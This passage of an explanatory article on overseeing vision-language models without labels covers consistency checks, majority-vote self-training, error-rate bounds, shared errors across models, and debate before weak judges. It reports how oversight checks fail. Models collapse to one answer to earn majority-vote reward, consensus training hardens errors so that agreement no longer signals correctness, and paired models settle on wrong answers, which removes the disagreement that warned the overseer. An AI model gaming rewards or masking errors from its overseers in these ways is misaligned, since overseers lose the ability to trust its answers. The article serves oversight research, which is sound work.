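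The proof assumes idealised updates and applies only when the model trains on one question at a time and resets after each. If the changes carry over, learning from one question can correct the answer to another. Kaya and colleagues tested three consensus methods in that setting on BAGEL-7B, a model that can interpret and generate images. The methods raised its scores by an average of 0.6% to 2.1% across 17 benchmarks.

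Training on consensus can still reinforce an error that a model makes throughout a dataset. On VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, BAGEL-7B often answered "unanswerable" even when the photograph contained the answer. With one consensus method, "unanswerable" was the majority answer in 99.2% of training steps. Most steps taught the model nothing, because its answers all earned the same reward. Of the few steps that taught it something, 79.3% made "unanswerable" more likely.

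### Fixing the answer before making the image

SIMIT avoids using the model's answer to the original question as a label. It works as follows:

1. The model sees the overseer's image and question and invents similar questions, each with an answer and a description of an image that would support it.
2. It generates the images, or writes instructions for a drawing program if it needs a chart or diagram.
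3. It compares each image with its description, and tries again if they don't match.
4. It discards examples that it finds too easy or too hard.
5. It trains on the remaining examples, or reads them as worked examples before answering the original question.

For the van, the model might write the question "What colour is the bus?", choose the answer "green" and generate a picture of a green bus. It can do this without identifying the original van's colour. The label can still be wrong if the generated bus is blue and the model's own check misses the error.

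A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged 12% of SIMIT's labels to be wrong, compared with 33–38% for the other methods tested. When the majority of 32 answers was wrong, SIMIT corrected it 14.4% of the time and the best consensus method did so 9.3% of the time. Each of the two also changed 2.0% of the right answers to wrong ones.

SIMIT's best version raised BAGEL-7B's scores by an average of 7.2%. The model gained 7.0% from reading the examples without any training, so training added little. Almost half of that 7.0% came from one captioning benchmark, NoCaps, where the score rose by 54%. Like COCO, NoCaps scores captions by their wording, so part of the gain may again come from learning the expected style. The researchers also used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose SIMIT's settings, so the method isn't entirely free of labels.

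### Evidence from text-only models

Researchers have studied consensus training more closely on text-only problems, mostly in mathematics. With a "majority-vote reward", the model answers a problem several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could earn the full reward by answering "0" to every problem. The example is hypothetical, but *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar. Qwen2.5-3B at first improved on science questions, but after 500 steps its accuracy collapsed as it moved towards giving the same output for every question. In the paper's main comparison, only models with extra mathematical training made lasting improvements. Llama-3.2-3B failed at first but improved under the same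 reward after the researchers had trained it on detailed worked solutions.

Other studies report that majority-vote rewards work almost as well as correct labels, which is surprising if they only reinforce the answers a model already tends to give. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at many problems together. Each training update adds up the changes from a few hundred problems. If 100 wrong labels each push the model one unit in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the combined push is about 10 units instead of the 100 it would be if they all pushed in the same direction. Correct labels tend to share a direction, so they can outweigh many unrelated errors.

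To test this, the researchers made about 20% of the labels wrong and compared the resulting update with the one from correct labels. On their scale, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Randomly chosen errors scored 1.01, which is 1 within the margin of error. The same share of errors scored 0.29 when they followed a rule based on response length. Real majority votes scored about 1 on all five models tested. Even among problems where the majority answer was wrong, the combined update pushed the model towards the correct answer in 82% of cases.

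Agreement became a less accurate guide to correctness after majority-vote training. Before training, the average share of answers that matched the majority was 9 percentage points higher than accuracy on the training problems. Majority-vote training widened this gap to 15 points, while training on correct labels left it at 9 to 10. On a separate set of 500 problems, majority-vote training raised single-answer accuracy by 24 points but majority-answer accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training on correct labels raised majority-answer accuracy to 84.5%. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more often.

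This account could also explain the results with images. Answering "unanswerable" to most photographs and misreading the scale of scatter charts are both errors shared across questions. The chart experiment also went through the same questions three times, and Wilson and colleagues expect such repetition to make errors accumulate. But they measured only text models, so nobody knows whether errors about images cancel in the same way.

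### What could preserve the signal

An overseer could keep some consistency checks out of training. Researchers have done this to see whether consistency generalises. Goel and colleagues, for instance, also tested their trained model on implied questions written by people, and its consistency rose much less on these than on program-written ones.

None of these experiments tested whether agreement on a withheld check still predicts correctness. Khanbayov and Kurban withheld types of chart but used the same check, redrawing, throughout. A direct test would measure the AUROC of agreement across rewordings before and after training a model on redrawings. Agreement might predict correctness less well after training, because a model that has learned to say "silver" however the photograph looks will probably also say it however the overseer words the question.

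Equivariance checks are more promising because they require even a hardened answer to change. A model that learned from its own consensus to misread an axis would pass every check that only redraws the chart, but it could fail when the overseer doubles the data or adds a constant. Khanbayov and Kurban have tried these edits only on models without consensus training, so the edits' value after such training is a prediction from the theory. The overseer should probably keep these edits out of training too, because a model rewarded only for doubling its answer when the data doubles could still multiply every value by the wrong number.

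Sadanandan and Behzadan ran blank-image tests on models trained for consistency and found that models whose answers flipped less also tended to use the image less. The test should catch a model that has collapsed to a single answer, because removing the image wouldn't change that answer. It wouldn't catch the model that calls the van silver if that answer comes from the photograph.

Fixed targets address the training itself. SIMIT's results show that training on labels chosen before the image exists can raise accuracy, but not whether agreement remains a good guide to correctness. The labels also need to come from something other than the model's earlier votes. Wilson and colleagues used the untrained model's majority answers as labels throughout training. These answers were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but moved the model much less toward the correct labels.

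An overseer with even a small labelled set could measure how often unanimous answers are correct, and repeat the measurement after each round of training. In the van example, this would reveal the problem even though the ranking of the answers had not changed. The labelled questions would have to stay out of the consensus training and resemble the questions the overseer can't check.

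## How much checking can consistency tests do for an overseer?

An overseer might use consistency tests to decide whether to reject a model, which of its answers to examine, or which answers to accept without examining them. Each decision requires knowing more about the model's errors than the one before.

### What a disagreement rate implies

Suppose an overseer asks a model many yes/no questions about images, each in two equivalent forms, and the two answers differ for 18% of the questions. Both forms have the same correct answer, so exactly one answer is wrong when the two differ, and both are right or both are wrong when they match.

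Let d be the share of pairs that disagree and w the share in which both answers are wrong. The share of all answers that are wrong is then

e = d/2 + w,

because half the answers in a disagreeing pair are wrong. With d = 0.18, the error rate is lowest when w is 0, which gives 9%. It is highest when both answers are wrong in all of the 82% of pairs that agree, which gives 9% + 82% = 91%. The answers alone can't narrow this range. (For questions with more than two possible answers, both answers in a disagreeing pair can be wrong, so the range is 9% to 100%.)

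An assumption can narrow it. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the other answer in its pair, then

d = 2e(1 − e).

Setting this to 0.18 gives e² − e + 0.09 = 0, which has solutions 10% and 90%. If the overseer assumes that the model is right more often than wrong, the error rate is 10%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a question that is hard in one wording is usually hard in another. Suppose instead that the model guesses at random on 36% of the questions and gets the rest right. Its guesses disagree half the time, so 18% of pairs still disagree, but 18% of its answers are wrong. If it also misreads another 10% of the images in the same way both times, the error rate rises to 28% while the disagreement rate stays at 18%.

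### Rejecting, examining and accepting

An overseer can reject a model using only the lower bound on its error rate. If a task can tolerate at most 5% errors, a disagreement rate of 18% rules the model out, because a model with 5% errors can give inconsistent answers on at most 10% of pairs. The overseer should allow for chance in small samples. With 36 disagreements in 200 pairs, the long-run disagreement rate could plausibly be as low as 13%, but that still implies at least 6% errors.

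*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm for graders. In one example, a group of human experts and GPT-4 each compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies and called each pair a win for one side or a tie. The humans called ten ties and GPT-4 called three. The alarm goes through every possible answer key and checks whether both graders could have reached a minimum accuracy on wins for each side and on ties. For these counts, any minimum above 46% sets off the alarm, so at least one grader must fall short of it, but the alarm doesn't identify which one. If the two graders had agreed completely, the alarm could not have ruled anything out.

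Contradictions can help an overseer choose which answers to examine only if wrong answers produce them more often than right ones do. The chart and photograph studies mostly found that they do, though the link was sometimes weak. Whoever examines the flagged answers must also be able to tell which are wrong.

The error rate among the answers that passed is w/(1 − d), and the overseer needs an upper limit on it to accept those answers unexamined. For the model with independent errors, w is 1% and the rate is 1/82, or about 1.2%. For the model that guesses on 36% of questions, w is 9% and the rate is 9/82, or 11%. Both models produce the same number of contradictions, so the overseer needs other evidence to tell them apart. The 1/L threshold for charts has the same limitation, since it depends on how a model's errors are spread.

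A labelled sample can help estimate how often answers that pass the consistency tests are wrong. If a specialist examines 300 randomly chosen answers that passed and finds no errors, the error rate among all such answers is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). This estimate applies only to similar questions and the same version of the model.

Another option is to use checks with a known limit on the chance of passing a false claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which acceptance depends only on passing such checks. If each check has at most a one-half chance of passing a false claim, whatever happened in the earlier checks, a false claim passes ten checks less than once in a thousand times. Rewording a question gives no such limit, because a model that misclassifies a white van as silver can pass any number of rewordings.

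### Triage with a budget of 100 answers

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and the overseer has time to examine 100 answers. A strict rule flags 54% of the wrong answers and 4% of the correct ones. A looser rule flags all of those and others, for a total of 71% of the wrong answers and 14% of the correct ones. These are probably the rates for the two thresholds in Khanbayov and Kurban's chart experiment, which measured them on errors that persist when the chart is redrawn.

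| Answers | Number | Wrong | Share wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both rules | 90 | 54 | 60 |
| Flagged only by the looser rule | 107 | 17 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 803 | 29 | 4 |

The overseer should examine the 90 answers flagged by both rules and then ten from the next group, which would find about 56 errors. The 900 unexamined answers would still contain about 44 errors, an error rate of 4.9%. Examining 100 answers at random would find only about ten errors and leave the rate at 10%. After the first 100 targeted checks, another 100 would find about 15 more errors, and a further 100 only about four.

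The overseer can put the answers in this order without labels, but can't fill in the last two columns, and so can't tell in advance when further checking stops being worthwhile.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), a consistency filter would have caught fewer than half of the errors. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on text-only finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as translating it or reordering the options, and made three variants of each kind. They then scored consistency separately for each kind, which gave 23,170 results. Flagging every score below 0.8 would have picked out 2,378 results, of which 801 were wrong. The filter would therefore have caught 40% of the errors while also flagging 7.5% of the correct results. Among the results that passed, 5.8% were wrong, compared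 with 8.7% overall.

A stricter threshold would have helped very little. Answers that were both consistent and wrong made up 5.24% of all results at a threshold of 0.8 and 5.05% when the filter required perfect consistency. The share of errors that passed the filter varied by dataset, from 48% on the easier of two exams for financial analysts to 83% on questions that required calculations from tables. Some of these may not be real errors, because a model that is right every time counts as consistently wrong if the answer key is mistaken. One of the ten variations also reversed the question, so giving the same answer to that variation was a mistake.

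### When no human knows the answer

Someone could eventually find the right answers in these examples, but Fluri and colleagues designed their consistency checks for cases where nobody can. Besides chess, they tested forecasts, whose answers nobody knows yet, and legal decisions, whose correctness people dispute.

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. In 10.9% of cases, the sum was more than 0.2 away from 1. When they asked about the same event in different words, the probabilities differed by more than 0.2 in 12.5% of cases. In 78 of the 1,560 cases in the legal test, GPT-3.5 denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the suspect's criminal record was worse.

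Rules like these can apply to images too, as in the earlier check that pairs a question about a giraffe with its negation. The researchers also checked quantities that can change in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest. Similarly, covering part of a photograph can't increase the number of people visible in it.

Editing an image is less exact than rotating a chessboard, though, because an edit may remove a detail that matters. A chess engine also has a record of wins that shows it is strong despite occasional contradictions, while a model that answers questions about unlabelled images has no such record.

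When the researchers searched for chess positions likely to cause contradictions, instead of choosing positions at random, they found up to nine times as many serious failures. An overseer can use such a search to show that a model has faults, but not to estimate its error rate, because the positions are no longer a random sample. Instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut failures on opposite questions from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. An improvement on one check may therefore not carry over to others.

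### Do different models make different mistakes?

An overseer can also put the same question to two models. This avoids the problem of rewording, and a disagreement still proves that at least one answer is wrong. The earlier formula also applies, with e as the average error rate of the two models.

With three or more models, the overseer can even estimate how accurate each one is, as Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) showed in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, provided that their errors are independent. For yes/no questions, let pᵢ be the accuracy of model i and Aᵢⱼ the share of questions on which models i and j agree. Then

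2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

Three models give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 82% of questions, each model is right 90% of the time, again assuming the models are better than chance. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, also used violations of logical rules, such as two categories that can't both apply. Their estimates came within a few per cent of the true accuracy on four datasets.

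If the models make the same mistakes, they agree more often, which makes these estimates too high. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 text models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy.

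GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also shared errors in the finance study. On the 4,264 items that both had answered, Zhang and colleagues expected about 45 shared errors if the models failed independently. They found 159 items on which both models were consistently wrong, and report this as 3.5 times the expected number. But the 45 seems to include shared errors of every kind, and there were 282 of those, so the true ratio is probably above six. Part of the overlap arises because some questions are hard for every model.

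Vision-language models share many errors too. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 of them, from eight families, on three VQA datasets. On VQA v2, the correlation between two models' scores across questions averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By one measure, the 17 models were only as varied as about three independent ones. A vote weighted by accuracy was right 86.7% of the time, barely better than the best single model (86.3%). Choosing the best of the 17 answers to each question would have scored 95.1%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong.

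*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between models with different architectures on MMMU's college-level questions. The difference may come from the questions, since models can be wrong about a specialised subject in many ways. In both studies, models of the same family shared more errors, so an overseer should choose models from different families.

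Even unrelated models may overlook the same part of an image. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the region that each question was about and measured how much the models' probabilities changed. Blurring tended to make little difference on the same questions across six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. In six examples, three models all gave a wrong answer with over 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant region hardly changed their confidence. Comparing these models' answers to yes/no questions like those would not have revealed the errors, because the wrong answers would have matched.

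### Debate before a judge who can't see the image

When two models disagree, an overseer who can't see the image needs a way to choose between their answers. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested debate between pairs of models, using four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each and only the questions on which a pair disagreed. Each model described the image and defended its answer for two rounds. A text-only judge with 32 billion parameters then read the descriptions and arguments and chose an answer. The judge's instructions included checking whether each model's arguments fitted its own description of the image.

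The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer and the judge questions it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions where each model disagreed with another.

| Model | Model alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
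| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

Debate helped the weakest model most. For Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest, the judge scored 5.5 points higher after debate than the model did alone, but only 0.6 points higher than after consultancy. On yes/no questions, exactly one of two disagreeing models is right, so a judge who guessed at random would score 50%. When one model was much more accurate than the other, debate could give worse results than trusting the better model.

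If both models give the same wrong answer, they don't disagree, so no debate takes place. On yes/no questions, this happens whenever both are wrong. On multiple-choice questions, they may choose different wrong options. The judge may then reject both, but it has to find the right option using only what the two mistaken models wrote about the image.

Shared errors therefore limit how much debate can improve accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes/no questions and both wrong on 6%. They disagree on 8% and are both right on 86%. A judge who settles 60% of the disagreements correctly raises accuracy to 90.8%, and even a perfect judge could raise it only to 94%. If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1% of questions, and a perfect judge could reach 99%.

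### How well do weak judges do?

An earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), found no clear benefit from debate on image questions when the judge could also see the image. Gemini 1.5 Pro was both judge and debaters on MMMU, and its accuracy didn't differ significantly between judging a debate and answering directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and another criticised it for a weaker judge. The judge's verdicts were better than under consultancy for three of five sets of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. A single critique provided almost all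 of the benefit.

A judge who can't see the image can check a critic's arithmetic and whether its claims contradict each other, but not whether a van in the image is silver. A judge model that can see the image could check more, but it makes mistakes too. *MJ1* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 reached only 70–76% accuracy on a benchmark for judging responses that involve images.

Letting models settle their disagreement has a different drawback. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models difficult text-only questions on which exactly one of them was right. Weak judges chose the right answer 49.2% of the time after a debate and 62.1% after the models had tried to reach agreement. The stronger model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, but an overseer without labels wouldn't know which one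 it was.

The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The initial disagreement had shown that one of the models was wrong. Once they agreed, that warning was gone, even though the agreed answer was often wrong. An overseer should record the original disagreements and examine those questions first.

### Who checks that two questions are equivalent?

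All these uses of rewording assume that the two questions have the same answer. An overseer who has less expertise than the model may not be able to tell whether they do. For example, someone without medical training might not notice that "a collapsed lung" and "lung collapse" in the *PSF-Med* rewordings refer to different conditions. A model that distinguishes the two conditions may correctly change its answer and look inconsistent, while a model that confuses them answers both questions the same way and passes.

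Faulty pairs also weaken the lower bound on the error rate. If a share f of the pairs aren't equivalent, all of those pairs might disagree without any error, so the bound becomes

e ≥ (d − f)/2.

If a model's two answers disagree on 18% of question pairs, at least 9% of its answers are wrong, assuming no pair is faulty. If 7% of the pairs are faulty, the rate found in the human check of MM-R3's rewordings, that minimum falls to 5.5%. If 18% or more of the pairs could be faulty, the disagreements don't prove that the model made any errors.

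The overseer could use another model to check the pairs. In the finance study, smaller GPT and Claude models approved 98.8% of the variants that larger ones had written. Zhang and colleagues chose smaller models because checking is usually easier than writing. But the approval rate doesn't measure how often the checkers were right to approve a variant. A checker may also share a misconception with the model that wrote the variant, especially if they come from the same family.

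An overseer can recognize some consistency relations without knowing the subject. Someone who has never heard of atelectasis can still see that "Is there atelectasis?" and "Is there no atelectasis?" need opposite answers, or that reordering the options in a multiple-choice question doesn't change which one is correct.

For other relations, a specialist can approve the wording in advance. A radiologist could confirm once that "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Is there air in the pleural space?" mean the same thing, and the overseer could then use the pair on thousands of X-rays. This takes far less work than labelling the X-rays. But if a question refers to something in a particular image, such as "the shadow beside the heart", the specialist may need to look at the image too.
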